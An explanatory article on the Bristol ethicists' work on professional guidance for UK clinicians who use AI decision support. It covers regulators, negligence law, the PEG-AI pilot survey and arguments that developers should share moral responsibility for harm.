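# Helen Smith, Giles Birchley and Jonathan Ives on professional guidance for clinicians using AI

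## UK clinical regulation and the Bristol papers

Helen Smith, Giles Birchley and Jonathan Ives are researchers at the Centre for Ethics in Medicine at the University of Bristol. Since 2023 they have written, in varying combinations and with others, about clinicians who use artificial intelligence (AI) when deciding on a diagnosis or treatment. Smith, a registered nurse and ethicist, is the first author of each paper. The work concerns the United Kingdom, where doctors, nurses and physiotherapists practise under the rules of statutory bodies that can end their careers. Smith and her co-authors argue that these bodies have given clinicians too little advice on AI.

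Suppose a doctor in a hospital skin clinic is unsure about a patient's rash and runs a photograph of it through software that identifies it as psoriasis. The doctor accepts this and sends the patient home with a cream, but the rash turns out to be a skin cancer that has had months to spread. Smith, Downer and Ives argued in the blog post *AI in healthcare* that an error like this will eventually happen however good the software becomes, because health services see patients millions of times a year.

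A doctor who uses AI may have to answer for that use to the regulator that keeps the register of doctors. The doctor may also have to answer in court if the patient sues, although the hospital usually pays in those cases. The company that built and sold the software has no professional regulator to answer to.

### Codes and fitness to practise

Ten organisations regulate health professionals in the UK, and social workers in England, by law. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) oversees them, auditing their performance and reviewing their decisions about individual practitioners. It also accredits the organisations that keep registers for occupations outside statutory regulation (PSA, *PSA welcomes National AI Commission report*, 2026), but does not register clinicians itself.

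Three of the ten regulators matter most here. The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors and, since 13 December 2024, physician associates and anaesthesia associates, according to the Professional Standards Authority's *General Medical Council (GMC)*. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) registers nurses and midwives, and nursing associates in England. The Health and Care Professions Council (HCPC) registers paramedics, physiotherapists, radiographers, dietitians and several other professions. The HCPC says it keeps the register, sets the standards for joining it, approves training courses and deals with concerns about anyone who may not be fit to practise. The other two do much the same for their professions.

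Each regulator publishes a code of general standards of conduct for everyone on its register, such as the GMC's *Good medical practice*. *Clinicians and AI use* (Smith, Downer and Ives, 2023) summarises what these codes require: clinicians must respect their colleagues, admit mistakes, tell patients when something has gone wrong and step in when a colleague is unsafe. The standards have to be broad because they apply to surgeons and psychiatrists alike.

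When someone reports that a clinician has fallen short, the regulator may open fitness to practise proceedings to decide whether the clinician may keep working, with or without limits. The General Medical Council's *GMC publishes fitness to practise data for doctors* gives the numbers for 2025, when the register held 410,566 doctors. Staff assessed 13,465 concerns and closed 12,146 at the first stage because they did not meet the legal threshold for a full investigation. Case examiners, who decide what happens after an investigation, considered 679 cases. They sent 184 to an independent tribunal, gave 110 doctors a warning, agreed restrictions on practice with 60 and gave advice to 16. The remaining 309 cases ended with no further action. Tribunals sat 160 times and found the doctor's practice impaired in 124 cases. They struck 48 doctors off the register, suspended 68 and put conditions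 on the licences of seven.

The forty-eight doctors were about one in 8,500 of those on the register. More than 90% of the tribunal cases involved criminal convictions or misconduct such as dishonesty or sexual misconduct. A doctor who makes one honest mistake with software is therefore unlikely to lose their registration, though being investigated is hard on anyone. The more common difficulty is working out beforehand what a broad code requires of someone using such software.

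Professional guidance, which is advice on how to act in a given area of practice, is supposed to help with that. It can come from a regulator or from a professional body such as a Royal College, which represents a specialty or a profession. A Royal College cannot strike anyone off, but its guidance carries weight. Smith, Downer and Ives describe the guidance's status as "quasi-legislative", because it defines the good practice against which others judge the profession. Departing from a college's guideline does not in itself break the regulator's code, but if a patient then comes to harm, the doctor will have to explain why they departed from it.

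The government is revising the law that governs the GMC. Its draft General Medical Council Order would repeal most of the Medical Act 1983, as the Department of Health and Social Care explained in its first consultation on the text. The department opened a second consultation, *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026), on 3 December. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (2026) expects the order to be the template for its own new legislation.

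### Negligence and the employer

A regulator protects the public and does not compensate the patient. A patient who wants compensation has to bring a negligence claim and show that the doctor's care fell below the legal standard and that this probably caused the harm. English courts set the standard with the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, provided the opinion stands up to logical analysis.

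In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how these rules apply to harm from AI. The taskforce is an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, according to *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, by the barristers' chambers 5RB. The statement does not bind the courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it (*AI and liability*, 2026). The statement's main conclusion is that English law can deal with AI through its existing principles.

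In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), another law firm, Clyde & Co, explains what that means for clinicians. The Bolam test stays central. Expert witnesses would tell the court what a reasonable professional would have done in that task and situation, and any relevant guidelines from regulators would form part of the assessment. Missing guidance therefore matters in court as well as before a tribunal, because the experts have one less standard to measure the doctor against. A doctor who did not understand the tool or properly check its output risks a finding of negligence. A doctor who refuses to use a good tool may also be at risk, and the taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does without a system that is effective at finding tumours. But if the doctor in the skin clinic relied on the output reasonably, there was no breach of duty and the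 claim against the doctor fails, even though the output was wrong and the patient suffered.

Most clinicians in the National Health Service (NHS) do not pay damages themselves, because their employer is vicariously liable, or legally responsible, for their negligence at work. AI has no legal personality, so a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the software, but it can be for an employee who misuses it. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, also owes its patients a duty that it cannot delegate. According to the taskforce's analysis, as reported by Mishcon de Reya, a hospital is likely to be liable when AI causes a harm that the hospital had a duty to prevent, even if it was not careless in allowing the AI to be used. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the developer, either through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under a 1978 statute that lets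 one wrongdoer claim a contribution from another.

All of this concerns money. A trust can pay a doctor's damages, but it cannot take the doctor's place in fitness to practise proceedings.

### People, products and purchasing

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), rather than any of the professional regulators, approves software. It regulates all medicines and medical devices in the UK and has to make sure that they work and are acceptably safe. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are worth adopting, given what they cost.

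NICE's advice can still influence patient care. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, imagine a plausible case in which NICE advises that a system may be used. A hospital buys access because of this advice and, having paid, expects its staff to use the system. The clinician's insurer and patient expect this too, although the clinician remains formally free to decline.

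By the time a doctor opens the software, several organisations may already have judged it safe enough to sell and good enough to buy. Those judgments don't settle what the doctor should do when the output conflicts with the doctor's own opinion. That question falls to the bodies that regulate professional conduct. Smith, Downer and Ives leave device regulation outside the scope of their paper but insist that it has to come first, because advice to clinicians won't get rid of a poor product.

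Regulation of AI products has moved faster recently. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare, which reported a year later. Its proposals appear in the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). New AI models would first be used under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation in stages. Monitoring would continue for as long as a device was in use, and the MHRA would get stronger enforcement powers. These proposals concern devices, although the commission's remit also included accountability and clinical practice, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The government has promised a formal response.

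### AI decision support and opacity

An AI decision support system (abbreviated as AI-CDSS or AIS in the Bristol papers) is software that uses AI to advise a clinician on diagnosis or treatment. Smith, Birchley and Ives give the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which processed a cancer patient's medical record, worked out the treatment options and ranked them for the doctor, who made the choice. The paper quotes an IBM consultant who was careful to say that Watson only made recommendations.

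Clinicians have long acted on the outputs of machines. When a heart monitor sounds an alarm, a nurse can quickly check whether the patient is deteriorating or has set it off by laughing. Clinicians often cannot check a decision support system's recommendation in this way, because the software has taken over weighing the evidence. Smith, Downer and Ives describe the clinician as a gatekeeper who says yes or no to the system's proposal. Unless the developer freezes the system before selling it, it may also keep learning after release, so the same patient could get a different recommendation a day later.

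The check is hardest to make when the system is opaque, meaning that its user cannot adequately understand the reasons for its output. Smith, Birchley and Ives illustrate what can go wrong with a case from Rich Caruana's research team. The team designed a system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The system, which never went into use, learned from past records that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatics in those records did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them to intensive care and the treatment there worked well.

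The researchers could see what had happened because they had examined what the system had learned. A doctor on a crowded ward who saw only a low risk score would have no sign that asthma had lowered it, and might send home a patient who needed intensive care. The paper concedes that a competent clinician should know better in this case. It is much less clear what a clinician should do when the system has picked up a pattern that no doctor knows about, because a surprising output may be either a mistake or exactly what the hospital bought the system to find.

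### Who wrote what

Smith and K. Fotheringham had already written about liability in the clinical use of AI in a 2020 article in *Medical Law International*. The discussion since then is based mainly on four publications.

In *Clinicians and AI use: where is the professional guidance?*, Smith, John Downer and Ives called for one set of guidance across the clinical professions. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the paper online on 22 August 2023 and in print in 2024. Birchley did not co-write it. Downer works in Bristol's School of Sociology, Politics and International Studies.

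Birchley co-wrote the companion paper, published online in *Bioethics* on 19 September 2023, with Smith and Ives. They argue that developers should share moral responsibility when a patient comes to harm.

In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (2025), Smith and Ives then asked 42 people in a pilot survey what such guidance should contain.

The most recent of the four is a workshop report, *How to guide and regulate for health and social care professionals* (Smith, Ives and colleagues, 2026). Smith and Ives, both Bristol researchers, prepared it with Patrick Murphy and Melanie Venables of the Professional Standards Authority after regulators, service users and members of the public met for a day of discussion on 27 February 2026. The Authority published the report on 29 April.

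## The case for one set of AI guidance for all clinicians

The 2023 paper on missing guidance was a reply to two 2022 reports by the NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, which planned NHS staff training at the time. For the first, *Understanding healthcare workers' confidence in AI*, researchers interviewed people about what makes clinicians trust or distrust AI. The second, *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in AI*, proposed training for five groups: the people who make policy on AI, buy it, build it, install it and use it.

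Smith and colleagues pointed out that the first four groups already had official advice, including a buyer's guide, while the clinicians who would use the software on patients had hardly any. They concluded that regulators and professional bodies should jointly write a single document on AI decision support for all clinical professions, and finish it before hospitals start using the systems.

### Neither tool nor colleague

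Regulators wrote their codes for clinicians who work with other people and with equipment. The duties to respect colleagues and to step in when one is unsafe apply to people, and existing guidance on technology assumes it is passive and predictable. Smith and colleagues think an AI decision support system fits neither category. It proposes a diagnosis or a plan, which a thermometer doesn't do, but a regulator can't hold it to account like a human adviser. A doctor therefore can't tell from the code whether an error in the software's advice counts as the doctor's own mistake.

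According to Health Education England, some of the people interviewed for the first report suggested that clinicians treat the output like a report from an outside specialist, such as a radiologist, who has seen some but not all of the relevant information. Doctors already know how to do this. They give a radiologist's report less weight if they know something about the patient that the radiologist didn't.

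The comparison helps, but it breaks down when the doctor doesn't know what information the software used, because a GP can ring a radiologist and ask. In another example from the same report, a GP uses software to test a mole on a patient at high risk of skin cancer, and the software classes the mole as benign. If the result already accounts for the patient's risk factors, the GP can be fairly reassuring. If the software used only the photograph, the GP should probably refer the patient to a specialist.

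General principles don't settle such cases either. *Good medical practice* requires doctors to base decisions on evidence and explain them in a way the patient can understand. In their codes, the GMC and HCPC also expect clinicians to be ready to justify their decisions. Health Education England's *Regulation and standards*, a chapter of the first report, acknowledges that this may be hard when nobody can explain how the software reached its conclusion. Smith and colleagues ask whether a doctor should offer patients a choice between a treatment the doctor can explain and one that the doctor can't explain but that may work better, and a doctor could defend either answer from the code.

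They also consider applying the rules for smart machinery to AI. INTELLiVENT is a ventilator mode that monitors a patient and adjusts its own settings, and clinicians are expected to supervise it almost constantly. This supervision works because a nurse can see how the patient is breathing. A hospital buys a diagnostic system partly to find things that clinicians miss, and watching the system closely won't show whether it has found one.

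People also stop checking a system that is nearly always right, which Smith and colleagues call "atrophy of vigilance". The device regulator, MHRA, has since raised the same concern. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), on a scheme for trying out regulation with developers, warns that users may look less carefully at outputs as they get used to an accurate system, so human oversight may not work as a fixed safeguard. Telling doctors to use their judgement doesn't help much here, because their judgement weakens as they get used to the system.

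Without more specific guidance, each clinician or hospital has to interpret the general standards alone. Smith and colleagues compare this to asking clinicians to "make it up as they go along". They argue that, at best, similar patients would get different care depending on where they were treated, which is unfair even if nobody is harmed.

### Training needs a standard to teach

The second report proposes a lot of training and a new role, the digital and AI specialist clinician, who would link the wards with the engineers. Smith and colleagues object that trainers have to teach people what counts as acceptable use, and no regulator had defined it. In a later framework, Health Education England told users to rely on broad ethical principles, such as doing good and avoiding harm, where no clear regulations existed. A course based on that advice might teach a habit that a regulator later treats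 as misconduct, and every university could design a different course. The specialists would also need a standard for their own work, and their colleagues would need to know when to consult them.

The objection is too sweeping. It holds for the part of training that deals with conduct, but much of the syllabus in Health Education England's *Foundational AI education for all healthcare workers*, a chapter of the second report, covers topics that need no ruling from a regulator, such as how algorithms learn, how developers test them and why people trust them too readily. The second report also says that most users relied on the companies that made the products for their training. Health Education England found no standards governing what those companies taught, so in practice sellers were telling their customers' staff how far to trust the products. This supports the argument more than anything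 in the 2023 paper does.

Smith and colleagues say that missing guidance puts three kinds of safety at risk:

- **Clinical safety**, which requires clinicians to understand how a system could help or harm a patient.
- **Professional safety**, which requires them to know what their profession expects of them and what counts as misuse.
- **Reputational safety**, which means protecting healthcare institutions from the damage that avoidable and predictable harms would do to their standing.

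Good training could provide much of the first without new rules, but not the second, because only the regulator can tell clinicians what it will accept.

The paper also says the two reports contradict each other. In the first, clinicians look to regulators for guidance on AI and for reassurance that using it won't threaten their registration. Health Education England lists professional guidelines "for all clinical staff groups" there as one thing that could build confidence. The second tells users to follow regulators' guidance, as if it existed. The official wording is softer than this suggests. Staff should be familiar with "any developed guidance from regulators", which can mean "if there is any", and Health Education England points them to *Good medical practice* where there are no guidelines for a particular product. But the second report also describes an imaginary X-ray tool, tri-X,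 whose users must follow "guidance from professional regulators", without any such qualification. The contradiction is milder than the paper claims, but a radiographer who had read both reports would still have had no such guidance to follow.

Staff were also supposed to be aware of liability issues, even though Health Education England admitted that nobody was certain who would be held to account if AI contributed to a harmful decision. The taskforce's 2026 legal statement has reduced that uncertainty for the courts, but it doesn't bind the professional regulators.

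### One document, written early

In 2021 a working group of the Society of Radiographers, the trade union and professional body for people who work in imaging and radiotherapy, published its own recommendations on using AI. Smith and Ives welcome them, but they don't want every profession to write separate guidance. A doctor, a nurse and a radiographer looking after the same patient could end up following three sets of rules about the same AI output. The professions also overlap more than they used to, since some nurses and other non-doctors now prescribe drugs. The 2023 paper therefore proposes enforceable standards for all regulated clinicians, set out in a document agreed by the regulators, the professional bodies and perhaps unions such as the British Medical Association and UNISON.

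Smith and colleagues predict that separate documents would conflict. They give no example of two professions issuing incompatible advice on AI, and in 2023 there was too little advice for that to have happened.

The statutory regulators have worked together before. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, their chief executives issued a joint statement on how they would continue to regulate. So they can agree on a text when they have to, although explaining their own approach in an emergency is easier than telling several professions how to use a new kind of software. The pandemic also provided an example of the problem, because many clinical bodies published ethical guidance separately during the first wave. Richard Huxtable asked in the title of a 2020 article where the national ethical guidance was, and the title of the 2023 paper echoes his.

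Smith and colleagues want the guidance written before AI systems are introduced, because late guidance could force staff to change their practice just as a system goes live. Many products are already past that point. Health Education England noted that NICE had published guidance on several AI products by 2022. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that US regulators had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. Any British guidance written now would have to fit habits that clinicians have already formed.

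The paper suggests five elements for it:

- how clinicians should work with the developers of a system, as well as with their usual team
- what knowledge and skills a clinician needs to use the system safely
- rules to make sure the system is safe, including against biased data and drift, the loss of accuracy when patients, practice or data change after training
- how to report problems
- when a clinician can or should decline to use the system and rely on their own knowledge

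The last of these would help the doctor in the skin clinic most. It is also the hardest to write, and the paper proposes no thresholds. Smith, Birchley and Ives add that the document could settle who is responsible for harm, perhaps by having clinicians and developers share responsibility and insurance.

### Systems that keep learning

When Smith and colleagues explain why existing standards won't do, they say they have in mind systems with "evolving functionality", which change what they do in response to new information. Few if any systems in clinics work like that. As Afdideh and colleagues reported in October 2026, developers generally lock AI devices once a regulator has authorised them. Developers must validate any later change and have it assessed. China doesn't allow devices to keep learning while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation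 perspectives* (2026). The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* (2026) explains that in Britain even a limited change may trigger a new assessment. The agency supports letting developers agree some changes with regulators in advance, but British law doesn't yet formally provide for this.

Drift can make a locked system less reliable even though its software never changes. Products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are even less stable. The MHRA found that their behaviour can shift significantly even when nobody has redesigned the product, and that without active controls they may start doing things outside their intended purpose. People at the agency's workshop also worried about changes to the underlying model that nobody downstream can clearly see.

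So the argument doesn't depend on systems that keep learning while in use. Without them, it loses little except the worry that the same patient might get different advice tomorrow. The software is still opaque, it still proposes the treatment, and clinicians still stop checking it. The pneumonia system that rated asthmatics as low risk would have been just as dangerous if it couldn't learn during use.

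### How much one text can cover

Smith and colleagues want a document loose enough to cover any system that might reach a hospital, yet restrictive enough to define misconduct. It is difficult to do both. They reject existing high-level guidelines on conduct as "functionally useless" because clinicians have to interpret them so heavily. A single text covering both a tool that sorts X-rays by urgency and a system that ranks cancer treatments could easily have the same problem.

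Drawing on interviews for the first report, Health Education England reported that general guidance might be enough for products with minor clinical consequences, but that riskier ones would probably need their own. The interviewees also doubted that NICE could keep up with every new product. The report suggests guidance for each clinical task instead of each product, so that one document might cover every tool for reading a chest X-ray.

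Some rules would work for any AI system. Without knowing much about the software, a tribunal could find out whether a clinician used a tool for something it wasn't designed to do, left it out of the patient's notes or failed to report a known fault. But whether the doctor in the skin clinic should have overruled the output depends on how well the tool performs on rashes like this one. One set of guidance could define several kinds of misconduct for all clinicians, but it would have to leave the hardest question, when to overrule a tool, to guidance on particular tasks or products.

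The Bristol authors allow for more specific guidance. In the 2023 paper, they expect guidance on individual applications to develop after hospitals start using them, and Smith and Ives later describe the common document as a foundation for guidance from each profession or specialty. This proposal is more modest and easier to defend than a single document meant to cover everything.

A different objection comes from a working group of the Federation of Medical Regulatory Authorities of Canada, which wanted evidence from real-world use to inform any guidance or minimum expectations for doctors. Smith and Ives, replying in 2025, accept that premature guidance could make clinicians too cautious or not cautious enough. But they say clinicians are already having to use AI and can't do so without any authoritative advice. They propose keeping the guidance outside the codes, so that a working group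 can revise it as evidence arrives. Regulators could decide later whether to move its principles into the codes.

This answers the Canadian worry but weakens the original demand. In 2023 the authors wanted enforceable standards, and they criticised the radiographers' recommendations partly for being unenforceable. Guidance outside the codes would have much the same standing as a Royal College's guideline.

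### The PEG-AI pilot

Smith and Ives ran the pilot survey for PEG-AI, their planned guidance, from 14 May to 14 June 2024. They proposed six broad themes and 15 specific items, which they based on the radiographers' guidance, a government guide to digital health technology, and AI ethics documents from the World Health Organization and UNESCO. Respondents rated each one as essential, important, somewhat important or not important, or chose "don't know", and could explain their answers.

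Of the 42 respondents, 19 were patients, 13 were clinicians and seven were academics, with one person counted in two groups. Only one respondent worked for a regulator or the Professional Standards Authority, although regulators would have to adopt the result.

Thirty-nine called preventing harm to patients an essential theme. Only 16 said the same of responsibility, which the survey defined as a clinician being open to praise or blame for the outcome of using AI. The specific items also varied a good deal:

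| Proposed item | Essential | Important | Somewhat important | Not important | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an AI out of service if it is suspected of posing a risk of harm that nobody can mitigate | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clinicians know they are responsible for their use of AI and its effects | 26 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Don't knowingly use an AI biased against the patient's characteristics unless confident of mitigating this | 23 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
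| Patients know when clinicians use AI | 23 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Clinicians obtain informed consent before using AI | 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Patients with capacity can refuse AI in their care | 18 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 7 |

The 38 votes for withdrawing a dangerous system mean less than they seem to. Hardly anyone would keep using software whose risks can't be reduced, and the comments show that respondents disagreed about when withdrawal is justified. One thought suspicion alone was enough. Another pointed out that drugs have side effects that doctors can't always prevent, and asked why AI should be held to a much stricter standard.

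The split over consent is more useful to anyone drafting guidance. Respondents in favour of asking for consent wanted patients to have the chance to ask questions. Others thought consent was necessary only if the AI acted without human oversight. One respondent asked what would happen to a patient who refused when the hospital had nothing else to offer, and suspected that asking for consent might be a way of passing the blame to the patient. Drafters will have to choose between these positions, and they can't do so just by counting votes.

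The survey's design makes its high scores hard to interpret. Smith and Ives recruited respondents through social media and existing networks, and they don't claim that this self-selected group represents the public. The survey had 76 questions, and many people's answers got shorter as it went on. Everyone rated the first item of guidance, but three people skipped each of the last two. The scale had three grades of importance and only one of unimportance, which biases the results towards approval. It also had no option for marking an item as harmful, so someone who thought a consent rule would damage patient care could only call it "not important".

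The written comments were probably more useful than the scores, and they led Smith and Ives to add three items. Clinicians should have training before they use AI, keep the knowledge and skills to work without it, and consider drift when deciding whether to use it for a particular patient. The last is a lot to ask of clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues tested an automatic drift detector on sepsis records from two hospitals. At its preset threshold, the detector needed batches of at least 500 patients to catch the difference between the hospitals every time. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing such a change unaided, so the hospital or the developer would have to watch for it and warn the doctor.

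The next survey is to be shorter and plainer, with brief case descriptions showing how clinicians might use AI. In their slides, *Professional Ethical Guidance for the use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (PEG-AI)*, Smith and Ives also plan a review of more ethics frameworks and a Delphi process, in which experts answer questions over several rounds to see whether they can agree. They propose an "AI risk observatory" where clinicians and others could report problems with AI in care. These reports could supply some of the real-world evidence that the Canadian regulators asked for. At the time of the 2025 paper, the larger study still depended on funding. Smith and Ives have since taken up some of the same questions at the Professional Standards Authority's February 2026 workshop.

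## Who should answer when AI advice harms a patient

Better guidance would prevent some harm, but a clinician who followed it perfectly could still act on wrong advice from an AI decision support system. Developers say the clinician must then answer for the result, because their software only makes recommendations and the clinician decides. In their *Bioethics* paper, Smith and colleagues argue that holding only the clinician responsible is unjust and that the developer should share the moral responsibility.

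Smith, Birchley and Ives describe the clinician as a "moral crumple zone", a term they take from a 2019 article on human-robot interaction by Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person acting as a moral crumple zone takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the company that built the system.

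### From influence to responsibility

The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. Prospective responsibility is a duty to take care in advance, such as a nurse's duty to look after the patients on a ward. Retrospective responsibility means having to answer for failing in a duty after harm has followed. Codes of conduct set out clinicians' prospective responsibilities and fitness to practise hearings enforce their retrospective responsibility, but developers have no equivalent.

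Smith and colleagues argue that developers have a duty of care towards patients, as clinicians do, and should accept it. A company that sells software to influence a patient's treatment intends to affect that patient, even if its staff never meet them. The company would have to work out how its system might hurt someone in a real hospital, reduce those risks and explain why it did not reduce any that remain.

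This step needs more support. Publishers of medical textbooks also intend to influence treatment, yet few people would say they owe a duty of care to every patient whose doctor reads one. Presumably the difference is that a decision support system gives advice about a particular patient. The paper doesn't make that distinction, but its argument needs something like it.

Smith, Birchley and Ives assess retrospective responsibility with a test that Giuliana Fuscaldo used in a 2006 article about whether genetic ties are morally binding. People are responsible for a consequence of their action if, and only if, they acted voluntarily and the consequence was reasonably foreseeable. The standard is what a reasonable person could have foreseen, so a developer who never thought about a risk can still be responsible for the resulting harm.

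Developers meet the first condition because nobody forces a company to make medical software. Clinicians meet it less fully because they are under pressure to use a system their hospital has bought.

The second condition is harder, because a developer often can't predict a particular wrong output. If developers could predict the outputs, the system would be unnecessary. But a developer can predict that some outputs will be wrong and harmful, and that a clinician will sometimes accept one without realising it is wrong. Smith and colleagues call such outputs "foreseeably unforeseeable", and conclude that the developer is responsible for many of the harms that follow. The clinician shares responsibility, and can fairly be blamed for acting recklessly or following a glaringly dangerous recommendation.

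Smith, Birchley and Ives are less clear about a developer that has taken every reasonable precaution. At one point they accept that precautions may protect a developer from liability for harms it foresaw, which suggests that only careless developers are responsible. Elsewhere they argue that some responsibility always stays with the developer because its system is part of the decision. The difference matters in practice because even a very careful company will sell software that sometimes makes mistakes. English law distinguishes negligence, which depends on carelessness, from product liability, which doesn't.

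### What each could have foreseen

Suppose a hospital had used the pneumonia system from Caruana's team, which rated asthmatics as low risk, and a doctor relied on the score to send home an asthmatic patient who then died.

The developer had the training records and could have known that they showed how patients fared after treatment. It could have asked whether treatment explained why asthmatics did so well. It also knew that hospitals would treat low-risk patients as outpatients, and could have foreseen that a doctor with too few beds in winter might accept a low score without questioning it.

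Even without knowing anything about the records, a competent doctor knows that pneumonia is dangerous for someone with asthma, so the doctor should have sought more intensive care for the patient whatever the score was. Smith and colleagues think both could plausibly share responsibility, since neither made sure that anyone identified the patient as high-risk.

This example makes sharing responsibility look easier than it usually is, because either party could have prevented the death with knowledge it already had. The doctor in the skin clinic, by contrast, was already unsure about the rash, and nothing in the output showed that "psoriasis" was wrong. The developer could foresee that its software would misread some cancers, while the doctor could foresee little more than that software makes mistakes. Under the foreseeability test, the developer therefore bears most of the responsibility,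 unless the doctor skipped an obvious precaution, such as asking the patient to come back if the cream didn't work.

### A check that the clinician can't carry out

Developers tell clinicians that an AI system is imperfect, so they should check its outputs, and that it can spot things clinicians can't. Both statements may be true, but they don't help a doctor who disagrees with an output decide whether to follow it. A doctor who follows a wrong output or overrules a right one will harm the patient, and when the system is opaque, the doctor can't tell beforehand whether the output is right.

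Smith and colleagues go too far when they call this a no-win dilemma in which the clinician is at fault either way. Whether a doctor is at fault depends on how reasonable the decision was at the time, as it does under the Bolam test. But the dilemma does count against the developer, because a doctor who can't tell good outputs from bad ones isn't much of a safeguard, however conscientious. The developer therefore shouldn't rely on that doctor when deciding whether the system is safe enough to sell.

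The paper also points out that clinicians who had to take all the blame would have good reason to refuse to use these systems, and patients would lose the benefits. But refusing also carries a legal risk, as the taskforce's example of the radiologist shows. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes the same dilemma. The society helps doctors and dentists with negligence claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to others.

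### Objections

One argument compares a clinician who uses AI to a consultant who takes advice from many people, makes the decision, and is responsible for acting on bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that a consultant can ask colleagues how they reached their opinions and has access to the same information. Nobody can question an opaque AI system in this way. This is a good reason not to put all the responsibility on the clinician, though the clinician still bears some for making the final decision.

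Another objection is that it hardly matters who is to blame, because the employer usually pays. Smith, Birchley and Ives answer that a lawsuit harms a clinician professionally and personally even if someone else pays the damages. They add that developers who never pay have no incentive to make a system safer than it must be to make a profit. They cite research on the car industry to show that a company may knowingly sell a faulty product because legal claims cost less than the profit it would lose by not selling it.

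The point about incentives is the stronger of the two, but it applies less where a hospital can recover its money from the developer, which depends partly on the contract. The Medical Protection Society has complained that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude their responsibility for how their systems perform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability 'gap' in AI health guidance* (2026). The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers in general have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

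Interpretable models might remove the problem. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wants AI used in high-stakes decisions to be interpretable. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument would have "less bite" if clinicians could really understand these systems, but they doubt that this will happen. They expect that as systems become more complex, the explanations will grow until no clinician could reasonably take them in.

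They give little evidence for this prediction, and their own example counts against it, because Caruana's team found the fault by examining what the model had learned. But their case against developers doesn't depend on the prediction. The maker of an interpretable system still intends to influence treatment and can foresee that a tired doctor will miss a visible error. Interpretability would increase the clinician's share of responsibility, since the clinician could have caught more errors.

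A developer might also warn users that outputs may be wrong and consider its duty done. Smith, Birchley and Ives accept that a warning discharges some of the responsibility. But if a company can foresee that clinicians will miss errors, that remains foreseeable even after it tells them not to. The content of the warning matters more than they suggest. A general warning about errors gives a doctor nothing to act on, but if the notice had said that the score was unreliable for asthmatics, the doctor would have known when to ignore it.

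### Dividing the responsibility

Smith and colleagues don't say how large each share should be. They expect it to vary between incidents, with someone examining each case afterwards. Ideally, that person would use criteria that clinicians and developers had agreed before anyone used the system, but Smith and colleagues don't propose any. They consider regulating the developer's staff as professionals but think it would be nearly impossible to identify which technologist had worked on the part of a system that failed. The company would therefore have to answer as a group.

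Two imaginary cases from the Medical Protection Society show that responsibility would depend heavily on the details. In one, a GP follows an AI recommendation to increase a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. A week later the patient is in hospital with a serious bleed. The GP had entered recent blood tests into the system, but the patient had also reported diarrhoea and vomiting. If the GP knew about the illness and the software had no record of it, the GP should probably take a larger share of the responsibility than if the software had all the information and still got the dose wrong.

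In the other case, AI screens a chest X-ray and finds nothing. A radiologist, reassured by this, misses an abnormality that turns out to be lung cancer. A later review finds that the abnormality should have prompted further investigation. The radiologist had the same image as the software, so the software's opacity doesn't excuse the mistake, although the reassurance probably made it more likely. The society thinks that doctor and developer should both be liable in each case, but doesn't divide the liability between them.

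Hospitals get little attention in the Bristol paper, even though a hospital chooses the system, trains the staff and largely decides how much time a doctor has to check an output. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) consider a wider range of parties, including hospitals, technology companies and even the people whose data go into the system. They warn that when many parties could be responsible, each may leave it to the others to act, like bystanders at an accident. Sharing responsibility won't make anyone safer unless each party knows beforehand what it has to do.

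### How far UK law reaches developers

Smith came to the moral question through the law. In a position paper from her PhD, *Artificial Intelligence to Inform Clinical Decision Making*, she recalls that her 2020 literature review found no case law on who would be responsible if AI advice harmed a patient. She and Kit Fotheringham then analysed negligence law in their 2020 article and concluded that clinicians were vulnerable to claims while developers might escape them.

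The reason was a doctrine called *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "a new intervening act". Under this doctrine, a free decision made after another person's mistake can break the chain of causation between the mistake and the harm. A clinician who accepts a wrong output makes such a decision. So even if a court found that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, the patient might be unable to prove that the developer caused the injury. Smith thought this unfair to clinicians and turned to ethics to challenge it. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith still thought courts would likely hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects.

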